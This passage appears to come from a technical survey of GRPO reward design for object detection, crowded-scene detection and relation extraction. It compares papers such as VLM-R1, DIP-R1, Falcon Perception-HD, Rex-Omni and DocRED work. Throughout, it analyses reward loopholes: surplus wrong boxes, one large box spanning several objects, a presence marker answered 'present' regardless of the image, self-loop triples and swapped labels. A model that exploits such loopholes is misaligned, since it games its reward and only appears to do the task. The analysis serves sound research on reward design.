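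The trained model also began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes. Given a tennis photograph and a list of targets that included a white swan and an incomplete apple, it first wrote that only the tennis-related objects were present, then drew boxes for those. Shen and colleagues call this the "OD aha moment" (OD for object detection). Identifying absent objects now helped the model because each invented object lowered its reward.

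The factor penalizes only surplus boxes. If the list is too short, the factor stays at 1, and the missing boxes lower the reward only through mAP. The factor also depends only on the number of boxes, not on whether they are correct. If the reference has ten boxes and the model has found five, it can add five wrong ones at the end of its list without lowering the reward.

After training with the corrected reward, precision rose more than recall at every model size:

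| Model | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | +11.3 | +10.1 |
| 7B | +19.7 | +7.8 |
| 32B | +16.8 | +1.1 |

The researchers link the smaller gains in recall to the penalty, which they think makes the model more cautious about listing boxes. That is plausible, but they compared the corrected and uncorrected rewards only on the 3B model, where recall was over ten points higher with the corrected reward. On that model, any caution the penalty caused did less harm to recall than the extra boxes it removed.

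Charging for false alarms isn't always enough to improve on plain AP. The team's notes on Hugging Face describe another reward, a weighted average of box overlap and a completeness score:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{miss rate} + \text{false alarm rate}}{2}$$

In runs on different training data, this reward reached 27.5 mAP, compared with 27.4 for AP and 27.1 for AP50. That single difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence for the notes' conclusion that AP consistently beats AP50. Adding a reward that favors short answers when they are correct raised mAP to 29.3 and precision from 71% to 77%. A further penalty on repetition lowered recall by about a point and mAP by half a point.

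### Rewards that count both kinds of error

Three later papers score missed and surplus boxes together. Neither they nor VLM-R1 trained a detector with an all-or-nothing reward, so all of this evidence compares one dense reward with another. Two of the papers call GRPO's usual signal "sparse", but only in the sense that it arrives once per output or gives no guidance on single tokens. A rough estimate suggests that an exact-match reward would have worked poorly. If a model finds each object with a probability of 0.34, about the untrained model's recall on COCO, and its misses are independent, it finds all the objects in a picture that has three about 4% of the time. About 73% of groups of eight answers would then contain no complete answer.

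Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DIP-R1*, trained models to find people in crowds. Their accuracy reward multiplies precision by a weight that grows with recall:

$$r = P\,(1 + R)$$

with recall rounded to one of 100 steps and an IoU threshold of 0.5. They argue that precision alone can't separate a nearly complete answer from a nearly empty one. In a photograph of ten people, one correct box and nine correct boxes both have a precision of 1. Their reward gives them 1.1 and 1.9.

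Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artemis*, match boxes with the Hungarian algorithm and start from an average of three scores. They then multiply it by two penalties:

$$r = \frac{\text{GIoU} + \text{label match} + F_1}{3}\cdot\frac{\min(L_{\text{pred}}, L_{\text{ref}})}{\max(L_{\text{pred}}, L_{\text{ref}})}\cdot\frac{\text{reference boxes found}}{L_{\text{ref}}}$$

GIoU is a variant of IoU that can be negative when two boxes do not overlap. The first penalty applies to both too many and too few boxes, unlike the factor in VLM-R1, and the second applies only to missed objects.

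*SupGRPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses text spotting, where a model must find and read each word in an image. It uses separate rewards for the precision and recall of the boxes, along with an F1 reward on the words and a format reward.

These formulas favor quite different answers. The table gives the rewards for three answers to a photograph of ten people, assuming that correct boxes fit exactly and wrong ones come last. Each reward is scaled so that a perfect list gets 1, and SupGRPO's two box rewards have equal weight.

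| Reward | One correct box | Five correct boxes | Ten correct and ten extra boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AP | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AP with VLM-R1's factor | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DIP-R1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Artemis | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| SupGRPO, boxes only | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With ten people in an image, F1 gives the same score for finding five with no extra boxes as for finding all ten with ten extra boxes. Artemis gives the longer list twice the reward, because a missed person lowers F1 and both penalty terms. DIP-R1 favors the shorter list, and rewards even a single correct box more than the complete list with ten extras. Its formula improves on precision alone but still discourages uncertain boxes. Once a model has one correct box, adding a second raises the expected DIP-R1 reward only if that box is at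 least 85% likely to be right, compared with 9% under F1.

### What the ablations can separate

Only Xie and colleagues swapped one way of combining precision and recall for another. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on images of artistic lettering:

| Rewards for content | Detection | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.3 | 70.2 |
| Words only | 61.1 | 83.2 |
| Words, and F1 on boxes | 69.3 | 83.5 |
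| Words, and separate precision and recall on boxes | 71.6 | 84.4 |

The researchers attribute the last step to F1's harmonic mean, which they think complicates the reward and slows learning. But the step could also come from giving the boxes more weight. Precision and recall can each contribute up to 1, so if the researchers simply add all the terms, the boxes count twice as much in the last row as in the row above. Doubling the weight of the F1 term would have tested this.

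SupGRPO also trains the model directly on the reference coordinates of boxes it has matched, which had a larger effect than the change to the rewards. GRPO without that training scored 62.0 on detection, 9.6 points below the full method, while separating precision from recall added 2.3 points.

Xie and colleagues also decided against partial credit inside an item. A word counts only if every letter is right, because the benchmarks work that way, and a reward based on edit distance might teach the model to settle for "Applo" when the image reads "Apple". The model thus gets credit for a partly correct list but none for a partly correct word. (Clay and colleagues had a similar suspicion about edit distance in the film-quotation experiment.)

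The results for Artemis are weaker evidence about its formula. On COCO, mAP rose from 15.4 for the untrained model to 31.0, and Sun and colleagues measured 21.6 for VLM-R1 in their own test. But Artemis first had supervised training on 80,000 COCO examples, and it also earned rewards for boxes in its reasoning. A version rewarded only for the single-box task reached 27.5. Adding the detection reward raised that to 30.7, so the whole formula accounts for about three points, and no run separates the effect of the two penalties from that of the average. Perception-R1, with the count-based reward described earlier, scored 31.9 in the same comparison. Artemis had higher average recall, 46.6 against 41.2, which would fit a reward that penalizes misses heavily, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

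Adding reward terms can also make training unstable. *Artemis* reports stable training with equal weights, but *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) describes a six-part reward with 15 tunable parameters that made GRPO unstable on a single-box task. Some of the parts partly canceled one another. Training was stable with plain IoU plus a format term weighted at 0.1.

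Designers have nonetheless kept to rewards that look at the whole set. *GroundAnything* (2026) gives a weight of 0.7 to the completeness of the set and 0.3 to strict localization. *VD-DeepStack* (2026), a system that looks for defects in images, includes the numbers of missed and false boxes in its localization bonus. (Falcon Perception-HD and Rex-Omni, which deal with far more crowded scenes, belong to the next section.)

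On a sample of 500 crowd photographs, DIP-R1 reached an AP50 of 30.3 with a reward for written reasoning, 34.6 after Park and colleagues added a reward for inspecting uncertain regions, and 36.6 after they also added the precision-recall reward. They don't specify which accuracy reward the first two versions used, so the final 2-point gain can't be read as the advantage over rewarding precision alone.

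Although their formula favors caution, the model still learned to find more people. On the full validation set, the 3B model's average recall rose from 15.3 to 45.2 and its AP50 from 12.0 to 35.5. SFT reached a slightly higher recall of 47.7 but a lower AP50 of 33.3, and the resulting model drew many meaningless boxes. Park and colleagues suspect that in crowded scenes, writing too many boxes helps lower the token-by-token loss that SFT minimizes, which would mean that a model can learn to write extra boxes even without a reward.

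## Scenes with hundreds of objects: a reward that counts misses and extras

A photograph of a packed stadium can show several hundred people. A model that lists them one by one tends either to stop long before the end or to get stuck listing the same person repeatedly. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such scenes with a reward that counts missed objects and extra ones.

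The model has 0.6 billion parameters and comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The institute's earlier paper, *Falcon Perception* (2026), described the version without reinforcement learning. The model receives an image and a phrase such as "person with an umbrella", and first writes a marker for whether any such object is present. For each object, it then gives the center, the box size and a mask, the set of pixels the object covers. The researchers used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and let only the text and the centers vary between answers. The model always used its most likely box size, and the part that draws masks stayed frozen.

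To compute the reward, a program pairs predicted and reference boxes with the Hungarian algorithm and accepts pairs with an IoU above 0.5. The reward is

$$r = -(FN + 0.3\,FP)$$

so a perfect list gets 0 and everything else is negative. With 400 people in the picture, a list that finds 300 of them and adds nothing gets −100. A list that finds 340 but has 120 extras gets −(60 + 36), or −96, and wins. F1 would rank the two the other way round, at 0.86 and 0.79.

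### When a box is worth drawing

Suppose the model sees what may be a head behind a pillar, and a box there would be correct with probability $p$. Leaving the box out costs 1 if the person is real, or $p$ on average. Drawing it costs 0.3 if it is wrong, or $0.3(1-p)$ on average. Drawing is the better choice when

$$p > 0.3\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{0.3}{1.3} \approx 0.23$$

With equal charges for misses and extras the threshold would be 0.5. The general rule divides the cost of a false positive by the sum of the two costs, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits it to Elkan. (Chaybouti and colleagues keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so training follows the threshold only roughly.)

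Because the matching is one to one, a second box on the same person always adds a penalty of 0.3. A box that overlaps its target by only 0.4 results in a total penalty of 1.3, because the object still counts as a miss and the box counts as an extra.

The threshold of 0.23 stays fixed as the model improves, whereas the F1 threshold is half the best achievable F1 and changes with it. The two thresholds are equal when the best achievable F1 is 0.46.

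F1 also penalizes extras more heavily relative to misses as the number of objects grows. *PinGround* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a single error lowers F1 when the list is otherwise perfect. With $n$ objects in the image, one false box lowers F1 by $1/(2n+1)$ and one miss lowers it by $1/(2n-1)$. With one object, the penalty for a miss is three times the penalty for an extra. With 100, the penalties differ by about 1%. An F1 reward therefore has almost no preference for recall in crowded scenes, where Chaybouti and colleagues wanted one. They chose the low penalty for extras because their model tended to list too few objects in such scenes, and they report, without figures, that heavier penalties worked less well.

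### More objects found with fewer masks

On the dense part of PBench, the institute's own benchmark, F1 rose from 72.3 to 80.5. It rose by about 0.5 to 2.7 points on the benchmark's five easier levels. The next table groups the images by number of objects.

| Objects in the image | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| 20–50 | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 81.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.7 |
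| 200–300 | 67.4 | 79.5 |
| Over 300 | 55.9 | 77.3 |

(The jump at 50 objects probably comes from the scoring. The dense images require an IoU of 0.5, while the other levels average over stricter thresholds as well.)

The original model could already produce better lists some of the time. Its most likely answer scored 72.1 on the dense images, but the best of eight sampled answers scored 79.0. GRPO can use the differences in score between sampled answers to train the model not to end its lists early.

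The original model also relied on two clean-up steps after writing its answer. One drops any object whose center is very close to that of an earlier object. The other, non-maximum suppression (NMS), deletes masks that overlap a better mask too much. With the center check switched off, 35.1% of the model's masks on PBench were duplicates that NMS would delete. After reinforcement learning, the share was 3.2%. The average number of masks per dense image fell from 182 to 156. The reward's penalty for extra masks is small, but it still discourages duplicates because they add nothing to the reward.

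New data could explain some of this. Chaybouti and colleagues trained on about 2,500 crowded images, for which people had corrected the model's predictions, and on 11,000 hard descriptions. They selected the descriptions from 200,000 candidates, keeping those for which GPT-5 judged the model's most likely answer wrong and at least one of eight samples right. Such prompts seldom produce zero-variance groups. To separate the effect of the data from that of the reward, they also trained the original model on the same examples by SFT.

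| Training on the new data | Dense F1 | Dense F1 without clean-up | Duplicates without the center check | Masks per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 64.9 | 35.1% | 182 |
| SFT | 77.3 | 62.5 | 46.4% | 248 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.9 | 80.4 | 5.1% | 165 |
| GRPO | 80.5 | 78.8 | 3.2% | 156 |

With the clean-up steps in place, SFT achieved 5.4 of the 8.6 points that GRPO gained, so the data accounts for well over half of that improvement. Without clean-up, SFT made the model slightly worse, while GRPO added 14 points. The paper's explanation is that during SFT the model always continues from a correct list, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The comparison isn't quite even, since SFT went through the examples once, while 600 GRPO steps of 64 prompts would cover them almost three times. More SFT might have raised dense F1 further, though nothing in the table suggests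 that it would have fixed the duplicates.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a much simpler model with 70 million parameters, based on Pix2Seq, an early system that writes boxes as a sequence of numbers and class labels. They trained it from scratch on public images, then for 500 steps with the count reward. F1 rose from 21.2 to 60.6 on VisDrone, a set of aerial traffic images, and from 14.3 to 59.6 on COCO. NMS alone would have raised the original model's F1 to 44.3 and 25.2. The starting scores were very low because the model had never learned to end its list, so much of the gain must come from learning to stop. There was no SFT control this time, but the reward clearly doesn't depend on Falcon's separate parts for centers, sizes and masks, or on the institute's data.

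### Does it help to grade the overlap?

The count reward treats a box with an IoU of 0.55 and one with 0.95 alike. An older reward does not. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, added up the IoU of all matched objects and subtracted 0.3 for each unmatched prediction. The two are closer than they look. Since every reference object is either found or missed, the count reward can be rewritten as

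$$-(FN + 0.3\,FP) = (TP - 0.3\,FP) - n$$

where $n$ is the number of reference objects. All answers to a prompt share the same $n$, so GRPO subtracts it along with the group average. What remains is the older reward with every match worth 1 instead of its IoU.

Chaybouti and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with the count reward and the graded reward. Both averaged an F1 of 58.7 on PBench, up from 56.7 before training. On the dense images, the model trained with the count reward scored 80.9 and the other scored 80.2. The graded reward didn't improve the mask overlap it measures, since matched masks had an average overlap of 67.7 with it and 68.0 with the count reward. The researchers also tried an F1 reward and report no consistent gain, but they give no numbers.

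This was a difficult test for a graded reward because sampling never varied the box sizes and the part that draws the masks was frozen, so a better fit could come only from better centers. The paper lists this among its limitations. A model that writes all four edges of each box would have more room to improve.

Rex-Omni is such a model. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, built it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained it by SFT on 22 million images, and then ran GRPO on 66,000 of them for about a day. For each reference box, the program looks up the predicted box with the highest IoU. If the label is right, that IoU is the score for the reference box, and otherwise the score is 0. Let $S$ be the sum of these scores, $n$ the number of reference boxes and $m$ the number of predicted ones. Recall is then $S/n$, precision is $S/m$, and the reward is

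$$F_1 = \frac{2S}{m+n}$$

A duplicate raises $m$ without raising $S$, so it lowers the reward. But the matching isn't one to one, so a single predicted box can score for several objects. Suppose four objects of equal size stand side by side without gaps. One big box around all of them has an IoU of 0.25 with each, so $S$ is 1 and the reward is 2/5, the same as for one exact box around one object. Under the count reward, the big box gets −4.3 and the exact box gets −3.

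On Dense200, a set of 200 photographs with an average of 91 boxes each, Rex-Omni after SFT answered 20.5% of the images with a single box that covered nearly the whole picture. GRPO reduced this to 3.5% despite the loose matching. Exploiting the loophole earns no more reward than one good box, while four exact boxes earn the full reward of 1.

| Training | COCO | LVIS | VisDrone | Dense200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
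| SFT | 68.2 | 60.3 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 72.0 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 78.4 |

These are F1 scores at an IoU of 0.5. On COCO, precision rose by 6.2 points and recall by 1.7. The pattern was the same on LVIS, a photograph dataset with over a thousand object categories, many of them rare. On VisDrone, deleting long runs of repeated boxes raised the SFT model's F1 to 62.3, about the same as the GRPO model's 62.1 after the same filtering. But the filter compares the number of predicted boxes with the number in the reference, so it can't be used on new images, which have no reference.

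The boxes hardly became tighter. At an IoU of 0.95, F1 went from 15.8 to 15.9 on COCO and from 10.6 to 10.3 on Dense200. Jiang and colleagues also compared the two versions on only the images where both had found every object and added no extra boxes. On those images, the average F1 over all IoU thresholds rose from 63.0 to 63.5 on COCO. So a reward graded by overlap mostly changed which boxes the model wrote, even though the model was free to adjust every edge. They didn't train a version whose reward counted all matches equally, so this supports Falcon's result only indirectly.

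Comparing the two finished systems wouldn't isolate the effect of their rewards, because they differ in too many other ways. Falcon Perception-HD has a fifth of Rex-Omni's parameters and scores practically the same on Dense200, at 78.1. It leads 73.9 to 37.4 on PBench's dense images, but the original Falcon model already scored 68 there before any reinforcement learning.

Scaling credit by overlap matters more when the program accepts loose matches. *EviRover* (2026) sets the IoU threshold at 0.1 for a spot-the-difference task, so that roughly placed boxes earn something early in training. If every match counted fully, a box with an IoU of 0.1 would earn as much as one with 0.9, so the paper scales the credit with the overlap. Falcon's threshold of 0.5 already excludes the loosest matches.

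Neither Chaybouti and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing reward on lists of boxes. They only compared one dense reward with another, or reinforcement learning with SFT. The likely reason is that complete lists of 300 objects would be so rare that nearly every group would have zero variance. Pinto and colleagues thought that even their graded rewards would be too sparse for a model without prior training on reference outputs.

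### A better F1 and a worse sense of what is there

Every image in Falcon's reinforcement learning contained the object in the prompt. The researchers then tested the model on SACO, a benchmark that also includes prompts for objects that aren't in the image. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well the model's yes-or-no decisions about whether an object is present match the truth. Here, an MCC of 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

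| Model | MCC | Macro-F1 | F1 on images with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.6 | 67.0 | 62.2 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 38.8 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| GRPO without the presence marker | 62.2 | 68.7 | 63.9 |

The model in the middle row had learned to output "present" almost regardless of the image, yet it looks best if judged only by F1. Answering "present" helps when the object is there, because the model now attempts masks it would have withheld, and these two F1 scores barely reflect the harm on images without the object.

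Chaybouti and colleagues explain that every answer in training began with the "present" marker, so training kept reinforcing it, and no image counteracted this. That can't be the full explanation, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and the marker comes directly after the prompt. If all eight answers begin with the same marker, their effects on its probability should cancel. The imbalance may have come from a few answers that began with "absent", listed nothing and received the lowest reward in their group. Training would then make "absent" less likely, and without any images where it was correct, nothing would reverse the change.

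The fix was to block the gradient at the presence marker, so that training adjusts everything else the model writes. MCC recovered to slightly above its starting value. Most of the apparent gain in macro-F1 disappeared, which suggests that most of it had come from the model answering "present" more often.

The researchers could also have added images without the object. The count reward scores these sensibly, giving 0 for "absent" and −0.3 for each invented box. (VLM-R1 produced surplus boxes for a different reason, since its reward ignored boxes for absent targets.) The researchers left such images out because they believe sampling can't improve a yes-or-no decision. Their comparison doesn't test this, and a group with both "present" and "absent" answers would seem to provide a usable signal.

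### Dividing by length

GRPO usually averages the loss over the tokens of each output, then over the group. For the same advantage, a token in a list of 50 objects therefore counts ten times as much as a token in a list of 500. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had pointed out that, in reasoning models, this gives short correct answers larger updates than long correct ones. The correct answer for a crowded scene has to be long, so Chaybouti and colleagues divided each output's summed token loss by a fixed constant instead of by its length, and compared the two versions.

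| F1 by number of objects | 50–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | Over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, divided by length | 80.6 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, divided by a constant | 80.2 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 69.8 |

The constant was 8.6 points better in scenes with more than 300 objects. It was up to 4.2 points worse in scenes with 50 to 300 objects, which a simple bias against long lists doesn't explain.

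One reason may be that the bias works in both directions. Dividing by length weakens the push toward a long, complete list, but it also strengthens the push away from a short list that stopped too early. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes both effects and finds that they roughly balance in GRPO. Chance may be another reason. Falcon's main run, which also divided by a constant, reached 77.3 on scenes with more than 300 objects, while the run in this comparison reached 69.8. Two runs with the same rule differed by 7.5 points, so a gap of 8.6 between the rules is weak evidence. The paper's argument also refers to complete answers of more than 30,000 tokens, although training cut answers off at 1,856.

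Whichever divisor a developer picks, the good and bad boxes in a list still get the same advantage. This signal is crude when there are hundreds of boxes, and two recent methods try to refine it. *Credit the Right Box* (2026) keeps the score for the whole output and adds a credit for each box, based on how the score would change without that box. Li and colleagues have their model answer separately for each point on a grid, giving either the box of the nearest matching object or "none", and credit each answer with its approximate effect on F1. Their method raised average F1 by 1.8 to 4.2 points across three models. Precision rose by 2.0 to 7.3 points, while recall changed by less than two points in either direction. They didn't compare the method with a single shared reward, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the finer credit.

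## Entities and relations: F1 rewards when the reference is incomplete

Relation extraction turns text into triples, each consisting of two entities and the relation between them. Take the sentence "We train a graph neural network for citation prediction and evaluate it on the Cora dataset." SciER, a collection of 106 annotated scientific papers, labels entities as methods, tasks or datasets. In its scheme the reference for this sentence might contain three triples:

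- (graph neural network, used for, citation prediction)
- (graph neural network, evaluated with, Cora dataset)
- (Cora dataset, benchmark for, citation prediction)

Suppose a model finds all three relations but makes two small mistakes. It writes "the Cora dataset", although SciER's guidelines exclude articles, and labels citation prediction a method instead of a task. Its F1 then depends on the matching rule.

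| A triple counts if the relation is right and | Correct triples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| both entities overlap with the reference | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| both entities match word for word | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| both entities match word for word and have the right types | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |

The superfluous "the" costs two triples, because the dataset appears in both. Papers that test on SciER usually report the two stricter scores.

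### Adding terms to F1

To give the model more to learn from than strict F1, Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, designed a composite reward called R2GRPO:

$$r = w_1 F_1 + w_2\,\text{span} + w_3\,\text{relevance} + w_4\,\text{rule}$$

The span term is the average word overlap between matched entities and their reference versions. "The Cora dataset" shares two of three words with the reference, so the example gets (1 + 1 + 0.67)/3, or 0.89. The average excludes missed and invented entities. The relevance term rewards the model for quoting evidence that occurs in the sentence, minus a penalty for long quotations. The rule term rewards reasoning that follows patterns such as "leads to" or "rule implies". A model could earn both rewards with a wrong extraction, since neither term compares the triples with the reference.

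*LA-RL* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces R2GRPO as a baseline for its own method, in which the model drafts an extraction, labels its errors from a fixed list and then revises the draft. Both papers train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 SciER examples. The table gives F1 for relations with word-for-word matching, on SciER's test set and on papers from outside its domain.

| Training | SciER, Li | Outside, Li | SciER, You | Outside, You |
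|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 4.2 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 48.8 | 42.3 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| R2GRPO | 54.6 | 45.7 | 61.5 | 38.8 |
| SFT on reasoning templates, then R2GRPO | 66.8 | 55.1 | – | – |
| LA-RL, first stage | – | – | 64.6 | 46.6 |
| LA-RL, second stage | – | – | 66.3 | 56.7 |

On SciER, R2GRPO beats plain GRPO by 5.8 points in the original experiment and by 24.5 in the reproduction. If the reproduction includes the SFT on templates, that could explain much of the difference. Neither experiment removes the span, relevance and rule terms one at a time. R2GRPO also prompts the model to quote evidence and name a pattern, so some of the gain may come from the prompt.

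LA-RL's reward drops all three terms, although its starting model had already been trained with them. In the first stage, the reward is the entity F1, plus twice the relation F1, plus 0.5 for valid format. The second stage adds the draft's relation F1. Scores rose by 1.6 points on SciER and 10 on the outside papers in that stage, but it also involved more training, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the draft term. The paper's ablation varies the revision step but not the reward. On SciER, free-form revision reached 62.7, revision with error labels but without the full diagnosis reached 64.3, and the complete method reached 66.3.

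You et al. also counted errors on SciER, and missing relations were the most common kind, at 37%. None of the six error labels covers superfluous relations. Whether a relation counts as missing or superfluous depends on how thorough the annotators were.

### True relations that count as errors

Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, studied what happens when the reference annotations are incomplete. DocRED, a dataset for finding relations across whole documents, has 12,275 reference triples in the 998 documents of its development set. Re-DocRED, a later revision of the annotations, has 34,631 for the same documents. Sun scored the same predictions against both to see which gains depended on triples missing from DocRED.

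Suppose a document mentions that Anna and Ben are married, and the reference contains (Anna, spouse, Ben) but not (Ben, spouse, Anna). A model that lists both gets an F1 of 0.67, because the reverse triple counts as a false positive. A model that lists only the annotated triple gets 1. With the missing triple added to the reference, the two scores trade places, and in GRPO so do the signs of the two advantages. Training on the incomplete reference therefore teaches the model to leave out something true. (Databases have the same problem when a correct SQL query uses columns outside the reference, as a later section describes.)

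The half-F1 rule gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Only 34% of Re-DocRED's triples also appear in DocRED. If the gaps were random, a true triple would have a 34% chance of counting as correct. Sun's best model reached an F1 of about 0.43 on DocRED. If that is the best achievable, a triple needs a 22% chance of counting, so the model should list only triples that are at least 63% likely to be true. With a complete reference and the same F1, the threshold would be 22%. Real gaps are not random, though, and a model can learn which kinds of relations the annotators tended to skip.

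### A composite reward and its side effects

Sun's reward for GRPO has three parts:

$$r = 0.7\,F_1 + 0.2\,\text{consistency} + 0.1\,\text{format}$$

Consistency is the share of applicable logical rules that the output satisfies, such as the rule that marriage holds in both directions. Sun took ten rules for DocRED from the public knowledge base Wikidata. The format part rewards valid relation labels. The weights came from preliminary experiments, and Sun didn't tune them.

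If an output triggers no rule, the reward leaves out the consistency part and scales up the other weights to add to 1. To explain why, Sun gives the example of a perfect list of ten triples that triggers no rule. The list would get 0.8 if its consistency counted as 0, and the model could raise that to 0.936 by inventing a married couple and listing the marriage in both directions. With the rescaling, the perfect list gets 1.

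The rescaling has a side effect of its own when the reference is incomplete. Suppose the reference has ten triples, including Anna's marriage to Ben in one direction only, and no other rule applies. The formula gives these rewards:

| Output | F1 | Consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.000 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Copy without the marriage | 0.947 | dropped | 0.954 |
| Copy with the marriage in both directions | 0.952 | 1 | 0.967 |

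The exact copy of the reference scores lowest. Adding the missing fact scores highest, so the consistency part of the reward does make up for the gap in the reference here, but leaving out the marriage entirely scores almost as high. The consistency part can fill few such gaps in any case, because only 6.8% of the triples that Re-DocRED adds follow from the ten rules.

Sun also discloses that an output made only of self-loops, which are triples that relate an entity to itself, gets a reward of 0.125, while an empty answer gets 0. The self-loop output has an F1 of 0 and no rule applies to it, but the format part checks the labels without checking whether the triples make sense, so it contributes 0.1/0.8 after rescaling. Self-loops count as false positives, but F1 can't fall below 0. This loophole matters only when the other outputs in the group get rewards near 0, since an output with valid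 labels and some correct triples gets more. Sun saw no sign that the model exploited it, and the share of rejected triples did not rise in spot checks.

### A gain that disappeared on rescoring

The experiment used versions of Qwen3-8B that Sun had first trained by SFT. One version learned to write only the triples, and another learned to write its reasoning and a consistency check as well. The GRPO results below are averages over three seeds. DWIE is a separate dataset of news articles with nearly complete annotations.

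| Model and reference | F1 after SFT | F1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Triples only, DocRED | 0.407 | 0.431 |
| Triples only, Re-DocRED | 0.339 | 0.334 |
| With reasoning, DocRED | 0.331 | 0.342 |
| With reasoning, Re-DocRED | 0.259 | 0.273 |
| Triples only, DWIE | 0.721 | 0.740 |

For the triples-only model, the gain of 0.025 on DocRED became a loss of 0.005 on Re-DocRED, which could be due to chance (p = 0.16). GRPO had cut the number of predictions by 18%, and about 20% of the deleted predictions were true relations that DocRED lacks. By the half-F1 rule, removing these predictions would have raised F1 on Re-DocRED only if fewer than 17% of them had been correct.

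On DWIE, the number of predictions fell by only 1.7%, and precision and recall both rose. This fits Sun's explanation that training gains are more trustworthy when the reference is nearly complete, though the two datasets differ in many other ways. The reasoning model's results fit it less well, because its gain was slightly larger on Re-DocRED than on DocRED. Reasoning models of this kind tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so GRPO may have helped this one partly by teaching it to finish its output, which raises the score whichever reference is used. The DocRED figures for these trained models come from logs because a hardware failure destroyed the original records.

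GRPO's effect depended on the learning rate. For the model with reasoning, a rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ changed F1 on DocRED by −0.001 in a single run, while $5\times10^{-5}$ produced the gain in the table. With only the lower rate, the lack of improvement might have been blamed on the reward. It is unclear how much the consistency part of the reward contributed. Consistency rose on DocRED but fell slightly on DWIE, from 0.909 to 0.900, so the DWIE gain probably had another cause.

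Better evidence that gaps favor deletion comes from an experiment without any training. Sun had GPT-5.2 criticize and revise its own extractions with a method called Self-Refine. The revision deleted about 6,900 triples, of which 14% were correct according to DocRED and 31% according to Re-DocRED. Half the F1 before revision was about 0.15 on both, so the same deletions helped under one reference and hurt under the other. Overall, revision raised F1 by 0.027 on DocRED and lowered it by 0.017 on Re-DocRED. (Nearly half of the DocRED gain came from entity names that the program could match more easily.)

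Sun proposes checking a reference before using it, by counting the triples that the rules imply but the reference lacks. The count is 1.71 per 100 reference triples in DocRED and 0.26 in Re-DocRED, the revised version. The check takes little effort and correctly identifies DocRED as the less complete of the two, but it greatly understates how much is missing, since DocRED lacks about two thirds of the triples in Re-DocRED.

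A reference can also be more or less specific than a correct answer. In *The Answer Lies Within*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that language models often miss the level of detail that annotators chose, for instance when the annotators distinguish the city of a company's headquarters from the country. Their model judges whether two sentences express the same relation. It gets +3 for a correct yes, +1 for a correct no, −3 for a wrong yes and −1 for a wrong no, plus a bonus for relevant phrases in its explanation if the answer is correct. The larger rewards and penalties for yes are meant to compensate for the rarity of true matches. Leaving the bonus aside, yes still has the higher expected reward only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

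### Relations in images

Relations between objects in a picture add boxes to the triple. Chen, Xiong and Yanai (2025), in *HOI-R1*, trained models to find interactions between people and objects, such as a person riding a horse. The model gives a box for the person, a box for the object, the object's class and one or more verbs. The reward adds up four parts, for format, object classes, verbs and boxes. The box part pairs predicted and reference interactions with the Hungarian algorithm and computes

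$$r_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{matched pairs}} \frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{person}} + \text{IoU}_{\text{object}}}{2}$$

where $n$ is the number of interactions in the reference. The paper's reason for this denominator is that there can't be more matches than reference interactions. That keeps the score at or below 1, but it also means that extra predictions cost nothing here.

The class and verb parts instead divide by the larger of the predicted and reference counts. Suppose a photograph shows two interactions, and the model correctly predicts both but adds two false ones with their own boxes. The format and box parts stay at their maximum, but the class and verb parts each fall from 1 to 0.5, so the total falls from 3.8 to 2.8. To prevent reward hacking, the researchers added a separate check that withholds credit for near-duplicate boxes.

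The formulas also don't check whether labels are attached to the right boxes, because the class and verb parts compare only labels and the box part compares only boxes. If one person rides a horse and another holds a cup, a model could attach "hold, cup" to the boxes for the rider and horse, and "ride, horse" to the boxes for the other person and the cup, and still get the full 3.8. The test would count both as wrong. Chen, Xiong and Yanai don't report that their models did this.

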